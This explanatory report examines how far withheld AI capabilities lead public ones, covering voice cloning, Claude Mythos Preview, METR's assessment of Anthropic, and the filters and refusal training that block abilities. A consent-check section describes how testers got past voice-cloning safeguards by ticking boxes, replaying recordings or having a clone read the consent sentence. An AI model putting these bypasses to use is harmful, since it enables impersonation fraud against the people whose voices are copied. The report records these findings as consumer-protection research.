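These lags roughly limit what one developer can achieve by holding a model back. If a company refuses to release a model about as good as the best public ones, people will probably be able to download an equivalent in three to six months, or six to seven for cybersecurity. A competing closed product may arrive sooner, as ChatGPT did while Anthropic was holding back Claude. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that by September GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities to build cyberattacks, though it was still 5 points behind on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

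The limit holds only if some capable developer is willing to release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai also began with a staged release, giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in August. If Z.ai had stopped there, the wait would have been longer. Five or more groups copied GPT-2 and kept it to themselves, so the wait for a public copy could also have been longer if two students had not released theirs.

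A withheld model may also be harder to catch up with than a released one. Open-weight developers can train their models on a stronger model's answers only if they can use that model. Published estimates of the lag come almost entirely from closed models that people could use, so they may understate how long it takes to match one that nobody outside the company can try. A detailed paper partly makes up for the lack of access, as OpenAI's did for the students at Brown.

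The lags also don't measure how far ahead unreleased models are. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI leaves out models without enough public test results. If a company finished a model three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matched it four months after the release, the published lag would be four months, but the capability would by then have existed for seven.

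## Voice cloning that large companies kept back and small ones sold

When a large company withheld a text or image generator, the public usually had to wait some months for a similar one. There was hardly any wait for voice cloning, in which software speaks new words in a particular person's voice. In January 2023, Microsoft researchers described a cloning system called VALL-E but did not release it. The same month, a start-up called ElevenLabs opened a cloning service to the public. Meta and OpenAI also built cloning systems and withheld them, so for years people could buy voice cloning from small companies but not from some of the most famous ones.

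### How software copies a voice

According to Microsoft's 2024 paper *VALL-E 2*, software trained on studio recordings of a single speaker can sound human. *Zero-shot* speech is harder because the software has to use a short sample to imitate someone who was not in its training data.

VALL-E needs three seconds of speech. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) treats the task as a language problem, with sounds in place of words:

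1. A program called an audio codec compresses the sample into a string of codes from a fixed list, a little like spelling out a word in letters.
2. A language model receives these codes together with the text of the new sentence.
3. The model predicts which codes would come next if the same speaker went on to read that text. It produces coarse codes one after another, and a second model fills in the fine detail.
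4. The codec turns the new codes back into sound.

The model can copy a new speaker's voice without further training. A recording that begins in one voice nearly always continues in it, so a model trained to continue recordings keeps the voice in the sample. It also keeps the speaker's emotion and the acoustics of the room.

Meta trained Voicebox on more than 50,000 hours of speech by hiding part of each recording and having the model restore it from the words and the surrounding sound (Le, Vyas and colleagues, *Voicebox*, 2023). To clone a voice, a user supplies a sample of it as the surrounding sound and the new sentence as the missing part. The model has to make the restored speech fit the sample, so it comes out in the speaker's voice. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) explains that the model learns a speaker's style this way without explicit labels.

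Voicebox fills the gap by *flow matching*, a way of turning random noise into speech in small steps. Training uses mixtures of noise, x₀, and real speech, x₁:

$$x_t = (1-(1-\sigma)t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

Here t runs from 0 to 1 and σ is a very small number, so the mixture starts as pure noise and ends as almost pure speech. The model learns to predict the direction from the noise to the speech, x₁ − (1 − σ)x₀, given the mixture, the text and the surrounding sound. To generate speech for a new sentence, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predictions.

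Voicebox was a clear improvement on VALL-E, released only five months earlier. Le and colleagues report that Voicebox made errors in 1.9 percent of words, against 5.9 percent for VALL-E, and scored 0.681 for similarity to the original speaker, against 0.580. It was also up to 20 times faster.

OpenAI's Voice Engine also turns noise into speech. It needs a 15-second sample of the speaker's voice and a transcript of that sample, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024).

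### OpenAI's four years of holding back

Microsoft's VALL-E and Meta's Voicebox were announced with papers and audio samples but no products. OpenAI used its system in products but did not let customers clone voices with it. It developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and used it from September 2023 for ChatGPT's spoken replies. In November 2023 it released a text-reading tool for developers with six preset voices, each based on a 15-second recording of a professional actor. The tool was a cloning system limited to those six voices, and a developer who tried it would have had no sign that it could copy anyone else.

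OpenAI had planned to launch "Custom Voices" on March 7, 2024, and had already set prices, according to BGR, which cites TechCrunch. The Japan Times (2024) reports that OpenAI planned to give as many as 100 developers access, but cut the number to about 10 after hearing from policymakers, educators and others. A company that has set prices presumably believes that its product works, so the cutback is strong evidence of restraint. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), which announced the smaller trial on March 29, cited the risk of misuse, especially in an election year.

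A year later, OpenAI was still testing Voice Engine with what it called a limited set of trusted partners. By late October 2026, it cloned voices from recordings only for "eligible customers," who had to contact its sales team. Any developer could generate an invented voice by describing it in words. GPT-4o, a later model, occasionally imitated users' voices by accident, and OpenAI had also restricted it to preset voices.

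### What people could buy or download

ElevenLabs charged as little as $5 a month for instant cloning. By March 2025 it had at least five competitors: Descript, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. People could also download cloning models, such as F5-TTS from October 2024 and *CosyVoice 2* (2024) from that December, and run them without any company's permission. Meta had held back its Voicebox model but published the method. Voicebox uses flow matching, as do F5-TTS and the later ZipVoice, which *X-Pred MeanFlow for Streaming Token-to-Mel Speech Decoding* (2026) cites.

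Some better-known AI companies now sell cloning too. xAI lets customers make a voice from a clip of up to two minutes. According to a June 2026 copy of its documentation posted by Tech Dev Notes (2026), the feature is available only in the United States, excluding Illinois, whose biometric privacy act covers voiceprints as well as face scans.

| Date | Held back | Available to the public |
|---|---|---|
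| Late 2022 | OpenAI develops Voice Engine | |
| January 2023 | Microsoft describes VALL-E | ElevenLabs opens its service |
| June 2023 | Meta describes Voicebox | |
| March 2024 | OpenAI limits Voice Engine to about 10 developers | |
| June 2024 | Microsoft describes VALL-E 2 | |
| Late 2024 | | F5-TTS and CosyVoice 2 |
| March 2025 | OpenAI is still testing with a few partners | At least six companies sell cloning |
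| June 2026 | | xAI sells cloning in most of the US |
| October 2026 | OpenAI clones voices only for eligible customers | |

Measured from VALL-E, the catch-up time was less than a month. ElevenLabs can hardly have built its service in response to a paper published the same month, so it must have developed the capability independently. The first version of the service may not have matched VALL-E, which needed only an unusually short voice sample. Within two years, though, listening experiments showed that ElevenLabs' clones could fool most people.

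### Whether listeners can tell

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 people from just two recordings each, then ran two experiments with 604 listeners in total.

In the first, 304 people heard two clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener judged them to be the same person 83 percent of the time. For two real people with similar voices, the figure was 11 percent, so listeners weren't answering "same" to everything.

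The other 300 heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They thought 67 percent of the real voices were real, but also 39 percent of the clones. Guessing would give 50 percent for both. A listener's impression that a voice is real is therefore weak evidence. If a call is as likely to be fake as real, deciding that it sounds real should raise someone's confidence that it is real only from 50 to 63 percent.

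Earlier studies had found accuracy of 70 to 80 percent, but Barrington and colleagues point out that those studies did not use the best commercial tools. The clips in their own study averaged about five seconds, and listeners did better on longer ones, so a fake call of 40 seconds might be easier to detect.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, got an even starker result in October 2024. They cloned 40 speakers with ElevenLabs, using about four minutes of speech from each, and played the clones and real recordings to 50 people in the UK. Listeners called the clones human 58 percent of the time and the real voices 62 percent. Researchers measure how well people can separate two such groups with

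$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where H is the share of real voices that listeners call human, F is the share of clones that they call human, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A score of zero means that listeners can't tell the difference. The average here was 0.10, which was not reliably above zero. For artificial voices that did not copy anyone in particular, another 50 listeners scored 1.30. When a third group heard all three kinds mixed together, they called 70 percent of the clones and 72 percent of the real voices human.

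Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from every recording and replaced any clones that had obvious glitches. That took away some clues, though a careful fraudster could do the same. The listeners in both studies also didn't know the speakers, so the results don't show how often a mother would mistake a clone for her son.

*VALL-E 2* describes its system as the first zero-shot one to reach "human parity." Nobody seems to have tested that system and ElevenLabs on the same listeners. But if people could barely tell a commercial product from real speech four months later, the withheld model can't have had much of an advantage on short, clean sentences.

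### How hard it was to clone someone without consent

In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning. Researchers could "easily create" a clone from publicly accessible audio using those four companies' products, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

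NBC Miami reports that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked customers only to tick a box saying that the speaker had agreed. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the testers got past that by playing a recording from a computer. Descript had the best safeguard, a consent statement that the speaker had to read aloud, but someone could still fake it by cloning the voice on another service first.

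OpenAI uses a similar check for its eligible customers. The speaker has to read a set sentence of consent, and the voice has to match the sample. This check presumably has a similar weakness, since someone could use a less careful company's product to clone the voice and have the clone read the sentence.

In July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleged that one of the six companies still relied on a checkbox. The company's service also displayed a script for the speaker to read, but accepted a recording of any words.

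### What someone watching the famous companies would have missed

In early 2024, smaller companies sold voice cloning to the public. Someone who checked only Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, and found no cloning service, could have concluded that the public couldn't clone voices. That is normally the safest conclusion to draw from a missing product, but here it was false because other companies sold the product.

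Unlike the 2015 observer of face recognition, who was wrong about the technology, the person looking for voice cloning was wrong about the market. Searching for "clone a voice" would have revealed the mistake. Better estimates of r or q would not have helped, because the person was applying Bayes' theorem to an absence of products when small companies were already selling them.

Crimes can also show which products are on sale. In January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told an estimated tens of thousands of people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, a magician made the audio with ElevenLabs for $150. OpenAI announced its limited trial two months later.

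### Whether holding back prevented fraud

Official figures can't settle this, because they don't separate voice cloning from other methods. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes about $632 million of that to investment scams, which may involve fake profiles, text or video instead of cloned voices.

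The FBI's closest figure for voice cloning covers "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing over $5 million to these scams, less than 1 percent of reported losses involving AI. The true figure could be much higher, since people who don't recognize a cloned voice won't report one. Businesses lost another $30 million to scammers who used AI to impersonate executives and other officials, but that figure includes written messages as well as cloned voices. The FBI's earlier annual reports didn't include AI totals, so the losses can't be tracked against the spread of cloning services.

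Critics of OpenAI's caution argue that it achieved little, since anyone planning a serious fraud could pay ElevenLabs $5 to clone a voice. GZERO Media's *That robot sounds just like you* points out that one responsible company does not make the others responsible. A commentator in another GZERO Media piece thought OpenAI didn't need a limited trial to understand the risks, since criminals were already imitating the voices of Biden and people's children.

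The case for holding voice cloning back depends on people who would not seek it out but might be tempted if it appeared in a product they already used. ChatGPT has far more users than any cloning start-up, so a cloning feature there might have tempted more of these people. Claburn reports that Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged that freely available tools complicate matters but still thought better safeguards at companies were worthwhile. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a petition based on the same view, that easy access makes fraud more common.

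OpenAI also used the delay to warn people. It showed the technology to policymakers from the summer of 2023 and urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. That advice was useful, but OpenAI could have given it while selling the product, and banks already had reason to follow it because other companies were selling voice cloning.

The large companies' restraint probably just sent determined fraudsters to smaller companies. It may have prevented some casual misuse, but nobody has measured how much. Doctors in OpenAI's trial used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumor, working from a video she had made for a school project. Most hospitals couldn't get Voice Engine, but they too could buy voice cloning from the smaller companies.

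## How far unreleased models are ahead of public ones

Voice cloning reached the public quickly because small companies could build it too. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable general-purpose models, so when one of them keeps a new model in-house, there may be no equivalent on sale. The *internal lead* is how far a company's best unreleased model is ahead of the best public one. If the lead is four months, someone who tries every model on the market learns roughly what that company's staff could do four months ago. Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best public models don't include the internal lead.

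### Measuring a lead in months or in points

A lead in months is the time between the day a company has a model and the day the public can use one as good. Nobody knows the figure until the public model arrives. A lead in benchmark points is the difference between the two models' scores on the same day, and it is available at once if the company publishes the scores. Dividing by the pace of progress turns points into months:

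$$\text{lead in months} = 12 \times \frac{\text{gap in points}}{\text{points gained per year}}$$

Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index, partly based on internal tests, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. Its estimates of how fast its models improved up to early 2026 range from 13.6 to 15.7 points a year. At 15 points a year, a 5-point gap is a lead of four months, or two months if the pace doubles.

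The answer also depends on whether a model counts as existing when its main training run ends, when staff begin using it, or when the company announces it. A second choice is whether to compare it with the company's own best public model or with the best from any company, since a company can be six months ahead of its own products and level with a rival's.

A model that a company uses internally may also be available to the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* mentions that OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Customers could use Codex too. So when a company says that its engineers rely on AI for most of their work, they may be using a model that anybody can buy, and the company may have no internal lead.

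### Early leads at OpenAI

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, according to *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. OpenAI has said it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and refinement before the release, so part of the wait went into making the raw model usable. OpenAI therefore had something like the released GPT-4 for at most about seven months before the public did.

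OpenAI kept the work behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret for longer. The model works through a problem step by step before answering. Shlegeris counts ten months from November 2023, when the project already existed under the name Q*, to o1's release in September 2024. The November 2023 version was presumably weaker than the one OpenAI released, so ten months is a better measure of how long the method was secret than of any one model's lead.

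A company can also release one model while holding back another that is better at a particular task. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had a different model that had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the public would not get that model for months. Anyone who judged OpenAI's mathematical ability by GPT-5 alone would have underestimated it.

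Shlegeris also estimated in 2026 how much more people inside AI companies know than he does. He imagined a crystal ball that showed him everything he would learn in the coming months, and asked how far ahead it would have to reach to be as useful as a job at a leading AI company. He estimated 2.5 months, and the AI company staff he asked gave a similar figure.

That estimate covers much more than models' abilities. Shlegeris thought the most valuable inside information was about how companies train models to behave safely, with capabilities second. He also hears a lot of gossip from friends at these companies, so an ordinary outsider would be further behind. On capabilities alone, he thought insiders had little advantage left, because competition was pushing companies to release models soon after testing them. He wrote that OpenAI probably could no longer hold back a leading model for seven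 months.

### Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic declined to release in April 2026, is the best-documented case. Staff began using it in late February, but outsiders had no official information about what it could do until Anthropic announced it six weeks later, in April. They then had test results, some from independent testers, but most people still could not use the model.

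METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March and estimated that it could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only five of METR's 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long. The result put the model at the top of METR's scale but could not show how far above the scale it was.

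Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, completing every step in at least one of ten attempts. *How good is Mythos?* argues that this did not imply a large jump in capability, because the publicly available Claude Opus 4.6 had already come very close. When a test is scored only on whether a model finishes, two similar models can look very different if one barely finishes and the other stops just short. AISI also expected Mythos Preview to succeed at first only against weak, unprotected networks.

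Companies with early access to Mythos Preview were impressed. The security firm Palo Alto Networks said three weeks of analysis with the newest models had matched a year of manual testing for weaknesses. But it was also using models from OpenAI and another from Anthropic, and it sells protection, so it benefits when customers are worried. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in Firefox and fixed 423 security issues in April, a record for the company.

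Mythos Preview's lead over public models in hacking lasted about two months, counting from when staff first used it to when any company released a public model that matched it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, and The Decoder reports that it did slightly better than Mythos Preview on similar simulated attacks.

On Anthropic's own index, the lead looked larger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Opus 4.6, released on February 5, scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. At 15 points a year, 8 points is a little over six months of progress. The higher figure in the title comes from fitting a line that bends at Opus 4.6. After the bend, the line rises 4.28 times as fast, so two months at the new pace equal about 8.6 at the old one. Because the graph has so few models, this result depends heavily on where the bend is placed. If it comes one model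 earlier, at Opus 4.5, the new pace is only 1.86 times the old.

The gap also shrank nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when the company announced Opus 4.7 for general use. Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above its earlier trend line and Opus 4.7 only 1 point above. The line had risen about 0.3 points in the meantime, so the gap between the two models was roughly 4.5 points, or three and a half months of progress at 15 points a year.

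All these figures are rough. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a digest of Anthropic's published analysis, explains that most of the available tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score less certain. A different but equally reasonable selection of tests could also have raised or lowered the score.

### Whether the danger was marketing

The Decoder said that describing Mythos Preview as too dangerous to release was a PR tactic that OpenAI had already used with GPT-2. Others suspected that Anthropic was building excitement before its stock market listing, perhaps for a model that was not ready to sell.

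The critics had some evidence that people were overstating the results. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview fully exploited flaws in a simplified copy of Firefox in 72 percent of attempts, and that figure spread widely. The copy lacked some of Firefox's important defenses, and nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that Mozilla has since fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the success rate fell to 4.4 percent.

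Anthropic's defenders replied that businesses do not usually advertise a product by calling it dangerous or publish long documents about its faults. Withholding the model also cost the company sales. Readers can accept the results from METR, AISI and Mozilla without trusting Anthropic's account of the model.

Those results show that Mythos Preview had the abilities in question, but not why Anthropic held it back. The reason matters to a forecaster because it affects how long the wait will be. A company that needs safeguards will release the model when it has them, while one that lacks the computing power to serve customers will release it when it has more chips. If the purpose was publicity, the wait could end as soon as the company had received enough of it.

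Claude Fable 5 went on general sale on June 9, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and three and a half months after staff first used it. The same day, METR (2026) published results for Mythos 5, which generally beat an early version of Mythos Preview on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and completed some that no public model METR had tested could do. If Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with added safeguards, as is true of the later 5.2 versions, the public then had a model at least as capable as the withheld Mythos Preview, apart from what the safeguards blocked. That timing fits the explanation that Anthropic needed time to build safeguards, but it also fits the suspicion that Mythos Preview was unfinished in April.

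Converting points into months can overstate a lead. The gap in April suggested a lead of about six months over Opus 4.6, but the actual wait was shorter because Anthropic's progress had sped up.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found that none of the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI was significantly more capable than the best models publicly documented by May 19, 2026. The documented models included Mythos Preview, not just models customers could use, so the best internal models could still have been substantially more capable than anything available to customers.

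### Proofs from models that nobody could buy

In the autumn of 2026, companies began to publish mathematics from unreleased models. OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, and *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) attributes them partly to a model that the public could not use. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, so probably no fast program can do it. OpenAI also supplied a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the October release in *The Mathocalypse*.

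In November an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in papers dated December 4. The papers construct spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

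A published proof is unusually good evidence of what an unreleased model can do. Outsiders usually have to take a company's word for a benchmark score, but mathematicians can check a proof without using the model that found it.

The proofs set a minimum for what unreleased models can do when a company puts a great deal of effort into a problem, possibly far more than any customer would get for a monthly subscription. They do not measure the lead over public models. That would require giving the best public model the same problem, computing budget and expert help. Companies also have little reason to publish the problems their models failed to solve.

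### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at unreleased models covers only Anthropic. METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

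*Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that METR's appendix lists four unreleased Anthropic models. One dates from 2022 and may be the early version of Claude that the company kept for safety research. The other three finished training between July and October 2026. The newest, which METR calls Model 4, scored 178.6 on Anthropic's index, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5, a public model.

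The gap is therefore 4.1 points. At the earlier pace of about 15 points a year, the lead would be just over three months. But METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which would make the lead about 1.7 months. That estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). Across that wider range, the lead is between one and three months.

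Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 four days after METR published its findings. If Anthropic built Fable 5.2 on Model 4, the public could use a version of that model within about two months of the end of its training.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The speed-up fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models in the index. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

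Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential details that rivals could use to speed up their own work. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts that it could not describe publicly. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Some of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings, so even people who saw all of it were uncertain.

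Redactions in public risk reports can obscure how much AI is speeding up a company's research. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was not false, but most readers would have assumed a figure well below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

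### Estimates that disagree

On November 24, 2026, Axios published Mills's report, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they had released and were struggling to make them safe enough to sell. People at the companies were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models, or even to stop training new ones.

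Two dozen sources are hard to dismiss, especially when they work at or around two rival companies. But they are anonymous, and people alarmed about a model are probably more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Mills also gives no scores or dates, so "far more powerful" can't go into the table as a number.

| Comparison | Period | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, end of pretraining to release | 2022 to 2023 | 7 months |
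| o1, earliest known work to release | 2023 to 2024 | 10 months |
| Inside information, as Shlegeris values it | 2026 | 2.5 months |
| Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5, on simulated network attacks | Early 2026 | About 2 months |
| Mythos Preview, first staff use to release of Fable 5 | February to June 2026 | 3½ months |
| Mythos Preview over Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 8 points, about 6 months at the old pace |
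| Model 4 over Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | 4.1 points, 1 to 3 months |

The estimates differ partly because they describe different periods. In 2022 OpenAI had no close rival with a chatbot on sale, so it could wait to release a model. By early 2026 several companies were releasing models every few months. Shlegeris's figure of 2.5 months fits the later period and does not contradict the seven months for GPT-4.

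The 8-point gap in April and the two-month gap on network attacks are for the same model at almost the same time, so the difference between them must come from method. The 8-point figure compares Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous product across many skills, while the two-month figure compares it with a rival's new model on network attacks alone.

METR's figures and Axios's sources are the hardest to reconcile, since the index shows a modest gap and the insiders describe a large one. A company could have finished another model in the few weeks between them, and METR's figures don't cover OpenAI, but the difference in method probably matters more. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already get nearly everything right, so a large improvement can add only a few points. An index that averages many skills also obscures a large gain in one of them.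 A model that proves famous conjectures might score only slightly higher than one that can't, if few of the tests contain problems that hard. The index is therefore a better guide to everyday tasks, and the insiders may well be right about research mathematics and hacking.

### Why the lead could grow

Faster progress widens the gap in points even if companies release models as promptly as before. The gap is roughly the yearly rate of progress multiplied by the fraction of a year that a company holds back its best model. A three-month delay therefore produces a gap of about 3.75 points when progress is 15 points a year, and about 7.5 points when it is 30.

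Unreleased models may themselves be speeding up progress. Anthropic informally polled its technical staff about Mythos Preview, and the 130 who answered thought, on average, that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company estimated that this translated into less than a doubling of overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes the evidence as extremely limited, and a quick poll on the company's Slack is a poor way to measure productivity. METR tentatively judged in November that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up at Anthropic by then.

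The delay before release may also get longer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports the 2025 interviews mentioned earlier, in which half of 20 researchers expected companies to keep models that could do AI research to themselves. On a broader question about systems with advanced coding or research skills, 17 of all 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve them for internal use.

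Their most common reason, which came up in 12 interviews, was competitive advantage. If a company sells a model that is excellent at AI research, its rivals can buy it too. This reason gets stronger as a company pulls ahead. Shlegeris expected competition to shrink the gap between unreleased and public models in the near term, but he thought the trend could reverse if one company's models sped up its research so much that it no longer feared losing customers.

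Computing power came up in 10 interviews. Companies must divide a limited number of chips between customers and their own research. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. On those figures, selling computing to customers would be more profitable than using it for research only if the company charged more than ten times what it cost. Larger models make the choice harder because each answer takes more computing. According to leaked information cited in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models bigger than the Opus line.

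In six interviews, people raised the risk that a capability would spread, partly through *distillation* (training one model on another's answers). Withholding a model therefore protects a company's lead both by keeping customers from using the model and by making it harder for rivals to copy.

Safety limits can increase or reduce the lead. Stricter tests before release increase it, and OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases. But Anthropic said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Slower training holds back the internal model too, so it may leave a company with a smaller lead than slowing only its releases would.

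The interviews are a rough guide to what companies will do. The team invited 182 people and only 25 agreed to take part, some of whom earlier participants had recommended. In ten interviews, participants also said that AI companies' dependence on revenue and investors puts strong pressure on them not to keep models secret. One participant, a start-up founder, thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, since the companies have to raise "another $20 billion every year" and need growing sales to do it. In seven interviews, participants raised the possibility that governments would stop a company from keeping such a model to itself.

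The founder was closer to the truth about Mythos, since Anthropic withheld a model in April and was selling a successor in June. The debate Axios described in November is about whether companies should keep doing this with models that some of their own employees no longer believe can be released safely.

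## Abilities that a released product refuses to use

A company that thinks a model is too risky to sell as it stands can keep it in-house or sell it with some abilities blocked. When Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale in June 2026, it blocked the model's hacking skills. Only a small group of organizations that defend computer systems got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions.

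A *safeguard* is training or filtering that makes a product refuse or block something the underlying model can do. In refusal training, developers show the model many examples of requests to decline, paired with the replies they want. A filter is a separate program that checks requests or answers and stops the ones it flags. Developers can also switch off a whole feature, such as descriptions of people in photos.

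Anthropic relied heavily on filters for Fable 5. When the filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's hacking tests, with the filters set to block such requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress. Yet Anthropic described Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model, as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. The model could therefore come first or last in a hacking test, depending on which version the tester had.

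The filters act in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but a biologist would trigger them far more often, because Anthropic set them to catch most questions about biology and chemistry. An evaluator who tested Fable 5 on biology and ignored the notices would mostly be grading answers from Opus 4.8.

### Why a refusal is weak evidence

By Bayes' theorem, a refusal lowers the odds that a model has an ability only if models without the ability refuse more often than models with it. Refusal training removes most of that difference. If a developer trains a model to decline 98 percent of requests to name people in photos, the model will decline about that often whether or not it can recognize the people, so a refusal leaves the odds roughly unchanged. A wrong answer is much better evidence of inability, because the model attempted the task.

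The words "I can't" in a refusal are little evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the developer often chose them. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, gives "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" as the desired reply to a question about a stranger's personality. When OpenAI graded the style of refusals, it counted only short ones as correct. Users can rarely tell from a short refusal whether the model is forbidden to answer or unable to.

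A refusal also does not show that the model could do what it was asked. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4V refused every request for a judgment that the picture could not support, such as which of two people was more dangerous. Nobody can reliably tell that from a photo, so these refusals did not conceal a useful ability.

### Faces that GPT-4 would not name

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022 and began giving outsiders access in March 2023. By the wider release that September, it had trained the model to decline to say who was in a photo or whether two photos showed the same person. OpenAI tested this with pictures of celebrities, members of Congress and employees. It reported that it could steer the model to refuse more than 98 percent of the time and reduce its accuracy at identifying people to 0 percent.

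According to the system card, OpenAI measured accuracy by having the model choose among five options, so a model that recognized nobody and guessed would have scored about 20 percent. The score of zero shows that the model was not answering, so it isn't evidence that the model couldn't recognize people.

The Decoder reports that GPT-4 could recognize prominent people, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not people with few pictures online. OpenAI was blocking this ability, which was too limited to replace a face search service.

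The restriction also affected people who had no interest in identifying strangers. Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind and low-vision people, used GPT-4V to describe photos from their phones. The trial grew from nearly 200 testers to 16,000 by September 2023, when they were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what they, their friends or their relatives looked like. The app described people at first, but then it stopped doing so, and faces in the photos appeared blurred.

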